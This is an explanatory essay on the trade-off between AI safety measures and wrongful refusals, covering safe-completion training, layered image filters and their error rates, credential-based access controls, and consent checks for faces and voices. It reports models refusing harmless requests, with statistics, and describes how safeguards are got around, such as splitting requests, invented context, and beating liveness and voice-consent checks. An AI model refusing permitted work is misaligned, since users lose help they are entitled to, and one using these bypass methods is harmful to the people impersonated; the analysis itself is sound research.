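A developer can change a and b at any time without retraining. With both set to 1, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights refused 10.1% of harmless factual questions, compared with 18.9% and 21.2% for two established methods that use reward models. Human judges ranked the new method's answers well above those of the other two for helpfulness and slightly below them for harmlessness.

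These figures support a smaller loss of usefulness, but one factual question in ten is still a lot to refuse, and the rate was 26.3% when the researchers applied the method to another model, Mistral 7B. Two simpler methods refused only about 7% but were clearly less safe. The result also depended heavily on how the vectors were built. When the researchers built the Llama vectors with a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, refusals rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. They acknowledge that their method does not fully resolve the trade-off.

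Both studies can be right because they compare different things. Tanwar and Atanasova found that adding a second aim disturbs the first. Liang and colleagues asked whether one way of combining the aims loses less than another, which can be true even if every way loses something. Their test questions were also easier, since plain factual questions look nothing like dangerous requests.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) found both effects in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. It measured over-refusal on harmless requests chosen because cautious models often refuse them. One method pushes the model's internal activity towards safer answers. Strengthening this push raised the safety score from 54.7% to 80.1%, but also raised over-refusal from 63.1% to 76.0%. A more selective change to the model's weights reached a safety score of 88.1% with over-refusal of 66.4%. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from the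 method used, though a developer who only tries the first method at increasing strengths may think it is unavoidable.

Better methods can remove that part of the cost, but not the part that comes from honest and malicious users sending the same words.

### Safe completions

Refusal training treats each request as a yes-or-no decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5. It begins with two requests for the same information: the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. One sounds like an engineering exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance." OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had been through refusal training, answered the first and refused the second.

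Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of guessing the purpose of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), and the reward is

r = h × s

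Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but no practical guide, so the scores for such a question might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions for stealing a particular car | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
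| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's broader interests, for example with a clear explanation and a safer alternative. Under the policy, the model should still refuse if the user openly states a plan to hurt someone.

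OpenAI trained two versions of a model, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions, with no other differences between them. It tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Outside reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

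Its failures were also milder. The reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its answers. This is an advantage over a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer, where a model that wrongly complies may give the whole dangerous answer.

An automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1 and safety advice that does nothing for the user's task 2. On malicious requests the new version gained more than a point, but much of that gain could come from politer and more informative refusals. On clearly harmless requests, where honest users have the most to gain, the improvement was small.

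*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. The approach works best when someone can separate the harmful part of an answer from the rest. Tom's email has no harmful part, so it would get the highest safety score, and the model's reward would depend on how well it wrote the email.

### Instant and thinking modes in ChatGPT Images 2.0

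OpenAI has also applied safe completions to images. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the product's standard instant mode with its thinking mode, which reasons about the request first and can search the web. OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts it had written to provoke prohibited images, and ran the set more than once in thinking mode to collect enough failures to study.

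| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited pictures that the safeguards missed | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

OpenAI attributes the fall from 22.0% to 6.7% to safe completions, because it trained the thinking model to turn a prohibited request into an acceptable one. This explanation is plausible, but the modes also differ in reasoning and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

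The last row shows almost no difference between the modes in what would have reached the user, because the filters caught a larger share of the prohibited pictures in instant mode. Thinking mode has the advantage of depending less on the filters, which caught prohibited pictures in 5.8% of attempts, compared with 21.1% in instant mode. In most of the remaining attempts, the model produced a harmless picture where it might otherwise have refused the user.

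The card reports how many of those pictures were safe but not how closely they matched the requests, so it is unknown whether anyone would have wanted them. The prompts were also deliberate attempts to break the rules, so the results are weak evidence of how the model treats an honest user whose request resembles one. The figures date from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6.

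### When a safer substitute is useful

A safer answer helps if it serves the user's broader goal. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars because they are worried about their own will be happy with advice on locks, but a list of safety standards won't help a licensed fireworks technician who needs the figures for an ignition circuit. GPT-5 left out those figures even when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier, which made it less useful to that technician than o3.

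A model can partly answer a question more easily than it can partly fulfil a request for a picture. A reader can use half of a text answer and look up the rest, but a picture with the important part changed may be worthless. If a museum asks for an illustration of a First World War field hospital and the model produces a clean ward full of smiling patients, the picture is safe but inaccurate.

OVERT's rewriting experiment gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because the researchers checked by hand whether the reworded requests kept their meaning. For requests about illegal activities, refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their meaning. Assuming the product draws what an accepted request describes, between 41% and 44% of users would get the picture they wanted, up from 26%, and most of the rest would get a different one.

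For sexual content, the same calculation shows no clear gain. Refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, but only 66.2% of the rewritten requests kept their meaning. Between 59% and 66% of users would therefore get what they wanted, compared with 63.5% before. Wrong pictures would have offset nearly all of the drop in refusals, whether they went to people who were previously refused or to other users.

A less drastic approach is to change the finished picture as little as possible. *SafeEditor* describes a model that inspects a picture and edits it, over several rounds if necessary. On prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, the model raised the share of safe results from 85.3% to 94.4%, while the automatic score for how well the picture matched the request fell only from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard, which intervenes before the picture exists, reached 96.9% safety, but its matching score dropped to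 25.1.

The same paper reports that SafeEditor wrongly rejected 0.13% of harmless pictures on OVERT. That figure understates the method's errors, because it counts an error only if the picture still fails after three rounds of editing. If the editor needlessly covers up a Renaissance nude and then accepts the result, an art historian who wanted the picture has lost it, but the error rate doesn't change. In a fair test, researchers would also ask honest users whether they could still use the pictures they received.

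Telling users when the model has changed what they asked for would reduce the damage. A museum designer who knows that the model left the wounds out of an image of a hospital ward can look for an archive photograph instead. Without that notice, a substitute can be worse than a refusal, because the designer may think the image is accurate and display it.

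## Checking requests and outputs with filters

OpenAI's image models still produce some prohibited images after safe-completion training, and the company relies on filters to keep those images from users. Because a filter is a separate program, a developer can tighten it or add a rule without retraining the image model.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a filter that other developers can use for free. The filter takes text, pictures or both, and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. It checks pictures for only six of them, all to do with sex, violence or self-harm. It checks only text for hate, harassment and illicit advice, so a developer who used it alone would have no check on hateful pictures.

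The filter's accuracy also varies by subject. OpenAI tested it on text, using a measure that averages the share of flags that are correct as the threshold for flagging is lowered. A perfect score is 1. The filter scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on how common each category is in the test. Still, it makes sense that sexual writing is easier to recognise than a threat, which may depend on who is writing to whom.

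### One request through an image product

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types "Remove the top." This is a harmless edit if the photograph shows a convertible, but a request for a fake nude if it shows a woman. OpenAI's image products check such a request at several points, and each check uses information that the others lack.

A system can check the wording of a request before it makes a picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes two such checks in the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. The chat model could decline to start the image tool, and if it did start the tool, filters checked the prompt before the tool made a picture. A prompt can reveal things that the finished picture may not, such as the user's purpose or the name of a private person whose face no software would recognise. Stopping a request at this stage also saves the computing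 power needed to make the picture. But some prompts are ambiguous without the photograph they refer to. "Remove the top" could mean a person's shirt or a convertible's roof, so a filter that blocked the phrase would also block harmless edits to photographs of cars.

OpenAI checks uploaded pictures with hash matching, in which software reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a library of fingerprints from known child abuse images. This method rarely flags a harmless picture, but it cannot find an abusive picture that nobody has added to the library. To find those, the company uses a classifier made by Thorn.

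In 2025 OpenAI used another classifier to detect realistic children in uploads, because it did not allow edits to such photographs at launch. The company tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults. Since it missed only about 1% of realistic people, it must have labelled roughly a fifth of the adults as children. In use, the product would have blocked edits to those adults' photographs.

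The woman in the example is clearly an adult and her photograph is ordinary, so neither the prompt nor the photograph looks suspicious on its own. Only a check that considers both together can distinguish this request from the one about the car. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 lists such a check for malicious edits.

If the request passes, the model makes a picture, and a monitor inspects it before the user sees it. This is the only check that examines the picture itself, so it can catch nudity that an innocent request produced by accident. The picture doesn't show whether the woman in it agreed to its creation, or what the user plans to do with it. The monitor is itself a model that reasons about OpenAI's policies, which narrows the gap in computing power that Ball and colleagues' proof about weak filters relies on.

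A later review of the account can cover many requests. If a user has uploaded photographs of 20 women and typed the same three words each time, the pattern is far more incriminating than any single request. The review can't stop pictures that have already passed the other checks, but it can prevent more of them. When someone tries to find child abuse material, ChatGPT now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). After repeated violations, OpenAI can restrict the account for longer, and eventually close it or report the user to the authorities.

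### How much a second check adds

For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured separately what its text check and its image check would have caught. In instant mode, the company's provocative prompts produced 685 prohibited pictures. A grading model had judged each picture ten times, and the company used the consensus. OpenAI's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Text check caught it | Text check missed it | Total |
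|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The text check alone caught 77.2% of the prohibited pictures, and the image check alone caught 87.3%. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%. Adding the text check to the image check raised recall by less than 9 percentage points, because the image check also caught 469 of the 529 pictures that the text check caught.

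Much of this overlap is to be expected, because an image check that catches 87.3% of prohibited pictures leaves only 12.7% for any other check to find. If the two checks' mistakes had been unrelated, the text check would have caught 77.2% of the 87 pictures the image check missed, leaving 20. It caught only 69%, leaving 27. So the checks tended slightly to miss the same pictures, perhaps because both apply the same policy and some pictures are borderline under it.

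Shared mistakes matter more as a developer adds checks. A third check with the same weaknesses would catch few of the remaining 27 pictures, but it would still add wrongful refusals of its own.

The text check is useful for more than the 60 extra pictures it catches. In the real product it runs first, so it would have stopped 529 of these pictures before the model made them, and the image check would have caught another 129. Recall also depends on the model behind the filters. In thinking mode, the model turned more of the provocative prompts into harmless pictures by itself, and the two checks together caught only 87.5% of the prohibited pictures that remained.

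### The price of extra refusals in GPT-4o

OpenAI's breakdown for Images 2.0 covers only prohibited pictures, so we can't tell from it whether the extra 60 the text check blocked justified the allowed requests it also blocked. For the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI published results for both prohibited and allowed requests. It tested the product with filters alone, and then with filters and the chat model's own refusals.

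On prompts from human testers who were trying to defeat the safeguards, adding the refusals raised the safe score from 0.955 to 0.971. The score for not over-refusing fell from 0.941 to 0.856. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the error rates, shown here with those from two other tests:

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Failed to prevent a prohibited picture | Refused an allowed request |
|---|---|---:|---:|
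| From human testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| From human testers | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated by software | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Generated by software | Filters and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat refusals eliminated about a third of the remaining safety failures and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. If both rates are shares of the same conversations, the refusals prevented 16 prohibited pictures and blocked 85 allowed requests for every 1,000 conversations. That would be worthwhile only if the harm from a prohibited picture were more than about five times the benefit of an allowed one.

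Most of the increase in over-refusal came from subjects where the rules depend on context. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, adding chat refusals to the filters cut safety failures on the human testers' prompts from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction, and it allows hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures, so the chat model had to tell allowed requests from disallowed ones on the same subject. For erotic pictures, which the company aims to prevent altogether, failures fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%.

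The trade-off looks much milder in the real-world test, where each error rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points, but equal changes in the two rates may affect very different numbers of requests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video model, uses the same two scores and defines the safe score as recall, which is calculated from prohibited material only. The GPT-4o addendum doesn't specify whether its scores work the same way. If they do, and 1 request in 1,000 is prohibited, then among a million requests the chat refusals would block 3 more prohibited requests and about 3,000 more allowed ones.

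### Sexual and political pictures compared

The card for Images 2.5 breaks down the results by subject. The table shows six of the nine categories for the more precise of the two models. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures, on the assumption that every blocked attempt would otherwise have produced a prohibited picture.

| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Implied recall |
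|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Prohibited pictures got through at similarly low rates for sexual and political prompts, but for different reasons. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, while 90.4% of the political prompts resulted in a picture that broke no rule.

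Sexual prompts usually ask for little besides the prohibited content, which is visible in the result. A filter can therefore recognise it, and the model has little to offer instead. The category covers sexual pictures in general, so the figure doesn't measure how often filters stop fake nudes of real people. It also doesn't measure the loss to artists who want erotic drawings of invented adults, which the rules prohibit.

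The political result is harder to interpret. The model may have softened a provocative request in some cases and drawn what the user wanted in others because the rules allowed it. The card doesn't report these cases separately. Suppose someone asks for a realistic photograph of a long queue outside a polling station. A teacher could use the picture in a lesson on voting, but it could also discourage people from voting if someone posted it as real on election day. A grader that examines only the picture would have good reason to call it harmless, because nothing in it is objectionable.

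OpenAI has also loosened its rules on depicting public figures. Its DALL-E models had safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure, but the GPT-4o generator could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI said the change could allow useful educational, historical, satirical and political pictures.

Wrongdoing had the lowest implied recall in the table, at 78%. One likely reason is that a picture can help someone commit a crime without looking violent or sexual. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that image models rarely refused requests for fake records and screens. OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive videos depend heavily on context and are hard for classifiers to detect. Bullying is also hard to detect, because a picture may be cruel in a way that only its target would understand.

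### The limits of a fixed set of prompts

OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, so the 2.86% rate for wrongdoing does not measure how often ordinary users receive such pictures. The test is better suited to comparing versions, because every model gets the same prompts. Images 2.5 showed prohibited pictures slightly less often than Images 2.0 overall, but the difference was not statistically significant overall or in any category.

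Some of the categories are also small. OpenAI doesn't give their sizes, but the percentages fit 193 sexual prompts and 282 political ones, with one prohibited picture getting through in each category. A result of 1 in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% on similar prompts. The perfect score for extremism probably comes from only 39 prompts, so the true failure rate could still be 7% or 8%. The low recall for wrongdoing is uncertain too, because it probably comes from blocking 25 of only 32 attempts.

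Users can change their request after a refusal, but a fixed set of test prompts stays the same. If a developer repeatedly adjusts its filters using the same prompts, the test score may improve more than the protection against new requests. Determined users still get past filters, and OpenAI accepts that some violations may get past its layered safeguards.

The grading can also hide mistakes. Software labelled the pictures, and OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors. The most worrying errors would be those the grader shares with the filters. If neither detected a new extremist symbol, for example, the picture would reach the user and the test would record it as harmless. People outside the company could find such cases by checking a sample.

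### What the missing over-refusal rates conceal

Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports an over-refusal rate, the share of allowed requests that are wrongly refused. A developer can catch more prohibited pictures simply by lowering a filter's threshold, but this also blocks more allowed requests. The published figure for Images 2.0, 96.1% of prohibited pictures caught, would fit a product that wrongly refuses 0.5% of allowed requests or one that wrongly refuses 5%. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts output at 4 billion pictures a week across its products. With 4 billion allowed requests a week, those two rates would produce 20 million and 200 million wrongful refusals.

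Without that rate, an outsider cannot judge whether the text check's extra 60 pictures justify using it, or whether a new version's filters are more accurate or merely stricter. A weak sign that Images 2.5 is not merely stricter is that, on the provocative prompts, its more precise model had fewer attempts blocked than Images 2.0 (21.9% against 23.1%) and produced more harmless pictures. This is little evidence of how the filters affect honest users, whose requests are mostly very different.

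OpenAI could have reported part of the missing information from the same test, namely how often its checks would have blocked harmless pictures made from suspicious prompts. Images 2.0 made 3,112 pictures in instant mode, and 2,427 of them broke no rule. The wrongful-blocking rate would be the share of those 2,427 that the checks would have blocked. The OpenAI card counts all 2,427 as safe outputs, whether or not a user would have received them.

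A single over-refusal rate can still mislead without a description of the requests. For GPT-4o with chat refusals, the rate was 14.4% on the human testers' prompts and 0.7% on the real-world ones. The first rate is closer to what a horror illustrator would see, because their requests often resemble prohibited ones, while the second is closer to what someone making a birthday card would see, so a useful system card would report both.

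The Sora 2 card shows that such reporting is possible. Testers supplied thousands of adversarial prompts, and OpenAI ran them through a version of the video model that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The company then applied its filters to the results, including the video frames and transcripts of the sound. This procedure tests the filters separately from the model's own tendency to refuse. Subtracting the published scores from 100% gives both kinds of error:

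| Type of video | Prohibited videos missed | Allowed videos blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The two columns together show choices that a safety score alone would not. The self-harm filter missed almost nothing but blocked more allowed videos than any other filter, which is consistent with OpenAI deliberately making it cautious. For sexual videos, both error rates were lower when a real person's likeness was involved, which a stricter threshold alone cannot explain.

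The table covers checks on finished videos, so it does not count people whose prompts were blocked. At launch, Sora 2 also did not let users generate public figures from text, so a satirist could not make a video of a president that way, and the 1.33% does not include that loss.

OpenAI continues to study wrongful refusals in its chat models. In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model improved at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones. For image products, outside tests such as Yang and colleagues' study of picture editing provide some of the missing data on wrongful refusals.

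Users' complaints offer some clues about where filters go wrong, but not how often, since people with no problem rarely post. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer quotes an error message showing that the check on the finished picture had blocked it as sexual. The programmer says that ChatGPT accepts many kinds of picture that the programmers' interface rejects. If so, this is the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found with DALL-E 3, which refused harmless requests far more often through ChatGPT. Another developer reports in *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"* that an app could not use pictures of burgers, fries and a map because software had flagged them.

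Better filters can reduce wrongful flags without letting more harm through. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images, developed with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the old tool flagged 100 pictures and 25 were abusive. The new one would flag 52 and still find about 25 abusive ones, so the number of harmless pictures flagged would fall from 75 to about 27. The comparison does not show how many abusive pictures both tools missed.

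Companies that tried the classifier early had varied results. At fal, which runs generative models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things for different groups of users, so neither is a general accuracy rate.

OpenAI published an evaluation of the classifier along with the tool. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this rare in a field where platforms have depended on a few opaque classifiers. They argue that evaluation details help platforms use a classifier effectively and help researchers improve it. For example, before choosing a threshold, a platform with few human reviewers needs to know how many harmless pictures they will have to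 examine.

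## Judging the user: stated purpose, accounts, identity and consent

A company can look beyond the request for facts that its filters don't have, such as who will send Tom's email or whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed to the edit. It can ask users who they are and what they want, review their past activity, or get proof of consent from the woman herself. An intent-based control is a rule that grants or denies help based on evidence of the user's purpose. Such evidence is useful only if it is harder for dishonest users to produce than for honest ones.

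| Evidence | What a dishonest user must do to fake it | What it takes from honest people |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason | Type a sentence | A sentence |
| The conversation so far | Invent a believable background | An explanation of the project |
| Behaviour across an account | Behave innocently for a while, or open new accounts | A stored history of requests |
| Verified identity or profession | Get false documents or a real accomplice | Documents, or an employer's confirmation |
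| Consent of the person shown | Impersonate that person | That person's time, and a scan of their face or voice |

### What users write and do

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message from a bank telling customers to confirm their passwords, and adds, "I train staff to recognise phishing." In the invented figures for that message, there were 50 honest requests for every malicious one. If 40% of the honest users mention staff training and only 5% of the fraudsters do, the ratio among requests with that explanation rises to 400 to 1. But fraudsters will soon learn that the explanation works. If all of them use it and honest users don't change, the ratio falls to 20 to 1, lower than the original 50 to 1, so the explanation counts slightly against the person who gives it. An admission of bad intent is more reliable, because almost nobody gains by faking one.

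A longer conversation gives the model more evidence of the user's purpose. A novelist who has spent an hour discussing a kidnapping plot has a better claim to a realistic ransom note than someone who asks for one with no background. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the user supplies this context and can make it up. A fraudster could paste in a chapter of someone else's novel. Users can also escalate over several messages, or split a harmful question into a series of ordinary technical ones. Many honest people never tell a chatbot why they are asking, so a model that expects an explanation will refuse some of them.

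An account's history is harder to fake than a stated purpose because building one takes time. For its Sora 2 video app, OpenAI combined software with human review to find patterns of misuse, and gave users a chance to respond when it penalised them. That chance matters because some honest people have suspicious histories. A fraud investigator, for example, might generate many fake invoices.

An account's history is of little use if a banned user can return within minutes with a new email address. Requiring a payment card makes returning harder and gives investigators a name to start from.

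### Access controls

Wybitul argues that a company should stop inferring purpose from text and check credentials instead. The proposed system has three steps:

1. The company publishes a list of risky subjects and the credentials that each one requires.
2. As the model writes an answer, software determines whether the answer belongs to one of those subjects.
3. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and either continues or stops.

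Users would need no credentials for everyday questions. For questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity, they would need an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. In borderline cases the model would answer, and the company would keep a fuller log for later review. The model would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

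Wybitul's system works well against users who split a harmful request into innocent-sounding questions. Someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system might instead ask which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that screens for bad intent would probably let this through because it sounds like a student's question. Wybitul's system would require a credential simply because the answer draws on advanced virology.

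For the second step, Wybitul suggests building the check into the model. A small module would learn the risky subject, and the model would learn to activate it whenever it needed that knowledge. Activating the module would trigger the credential check. This detector would be part of the model, whereas a separate filter may be weaker than the model it guards. Wybitul presents the idea as a theory that still needs testing.

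*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each restricted subject to a model's ordinary network, called the core. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module learns from all of them, while the core learns from only some. After training, the company can switch the module off for most users and on for approved virologists. The method doesn't rely on detecting risky questions, because users without access get a model that lacks most of the restricted knowledge.

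The team trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and on four special subjects, in this case virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a subject's module worked about as well as leaving that subject out of the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one. The removed abilities were also harder to restore by retraining on about half a million tokens than abilities removed from a finished model, though the researchers expect a determined attacker with more data to recover some of them. One training run produced five versions of the model at a fifth of the cost of training them separately. Removal became more effective as the models grew, up to 5 billion weights.

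GRAM makes Wybitul's proposal more practical, but a credential is evidence of someone's job, not their intentions. A virologist at a recognised laboratory may have bad intentions. A front organisation with real employees, like the Russian-run research centre whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned, might pass a check based on email addresses and affiliation. Access controls reduce the share of malicious users among those who get help. They work best when few people have a legitimate need for the ability and an institution can vouch for most of them.

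### Credentials for ordinary writing and pictures

Almost everyone has an honest need to write emails, so a user's profession can't distinguish Tom from the fraudster. Because Wybitul's proposal requires no credentials for everyday requests, anyone can still generate the phishing email.

Switchable modules wouldn't help either, because persuasive writing is not a separate subject. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models on 2 million simple children's stories and made four of the 48 topics switchable, including "A Deadline or Time Limit". With that module off, the model predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model trained without any such stories reached 65%. Models evidently learn much of how to write about deadlines from stories about other things, and the same is probably true of writing an email that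 asks for figures by five o'clock.

Credentials are more promising for some pictures. A company could let medical illustrators generate anatomical nudes after a hospital or publisher confirmed their occupation, which would restore some of the uses that honest users lose when a developer removes nudity from a model. A retired painter or an art student without an institutional address would still not have access.

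Requiring users to prove a relevant profession works badly for political pictures. Satirists, teachers and people arguing about politics with their neighbours all have good reasons to make them, and few could provide such proof. A company that accepted only accredited journalists would have to decide who counts as one, and a propagandist with a registered institute might be among the people best able to provide the paperwork.

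### Consent to use a face

A company can ask the person shown for consent instead of guessing at the user's purpose. At its launch in September 2025, the Sora 2 app blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. The app scanned a user's face and performed a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*). The user could then let friends put that likeness in their videos. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs of people, which made it harder to get around the rule with a stranger's picture.

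Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, defeated the check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage from interviews and earnings calls to impersonate executives and entertainers to the app, and succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI called the researchers' system sophisticated, while Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, thought any smart 15- or 16-year-old could find the tools. Both companies had a commercial interest in what they said, but the speed of the attack supports Colman's view.

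The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI called the videos unintentional and strengthened its safeguards. The case exposed a different weakness in opt-in rules, which have to protect people who never signed up even though the company has no scan of them to compare with the finished video. The company can recognise famous faces by other means, or block all realistic people, which also blocks harmless videos.

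Consent rules also need to account for people who cannot consent. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what the company called disrespectful depictions. A ban on depicting any dead person who never opted in would prevent such videos, but it would also rule out most historical reconstructions. Living politicians can consent but have little reason to let a satirist depict them, so a strict consent rule lets them veto realistic mockery.

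OpenAI later gave consenting users more control over their likeness but reduced the control other people had over theirs. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could withdraw access to their likeness at any time, see every video that included it, including other people's drafts, and choose stricter settings that limited embarrassing scenes. But by March 2026, the app also accepted photographs of other people if the uploader attested that the people pictured had agreed. OpenAI applied tighter content rules to these videos to compensate. That may be a reasonable exchange for family pictures, but it meant that OpenAI accepted a stranger's word as evidence of consent instead of requiring a face scan from the person pictured.

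OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products, so the closure is not evidence that consent controls drove users away. The app also closed too soon to show how well its later controls worked.

### Consent to copy a voice

A reliable consent check for voices has to make two comparisons. The company gives the speaker a new sentence to read aloud, and software confirms that the recording contains those words. This prevents someone from submitting an old interview as consent. The software must also confirm that the voice reading the sentence matches the voice in the sample to be cloned, or a fraudster could read the sentence themselves.

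Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, found in a test published in March 2025 that most companies made neither comparison. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, described the results to a Senate subcommittee. The testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio with six products. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to declare, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI asked for a specific spoken phrase. Four of the six companies required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

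Of the two stricter checks, Resemble AI's was easier to beat. According to NBC Miami, the testers got past its demand for a live recording by playing audio from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was hard to fake without first cloning the voice with another company's product. Even a good check therefore depends partly on the weakest one in the market, because a fraudster can make a clone with the less strict product and use it to read the consent statement.

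More than a year later, another group tested Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for American regulators, reports that the product now asked users to read a script but accepted any words, and that users could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message from a fake phone call that had discouraged voting in New Hampshire in 2024. They also generated the voice of a frightened grandchild asking for $5,000 in bail. A draft complaint presents only one side, but these tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

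Such a check might be worse than none if it persuades people that the company verifies consent. But a strict script requirement would exclude someone with ALS who can no longer speak and wants to rebuild a voice from old recordings. A company could have its staff handle such cases. Consumer Reports suggested that companies consider supervising voice cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. Supervision would be slower and more expensive.

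### Meta's public profiles

Meta took the opposite approach to consent in July 2026. Its new image generator, Muse Image, let people tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that account holders were included unless they opted out, and that Meta didn't notify them when someone used their likeness. Bradbury's *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* (2026) points out that pictures already made stayed in circulation after a person opted out.

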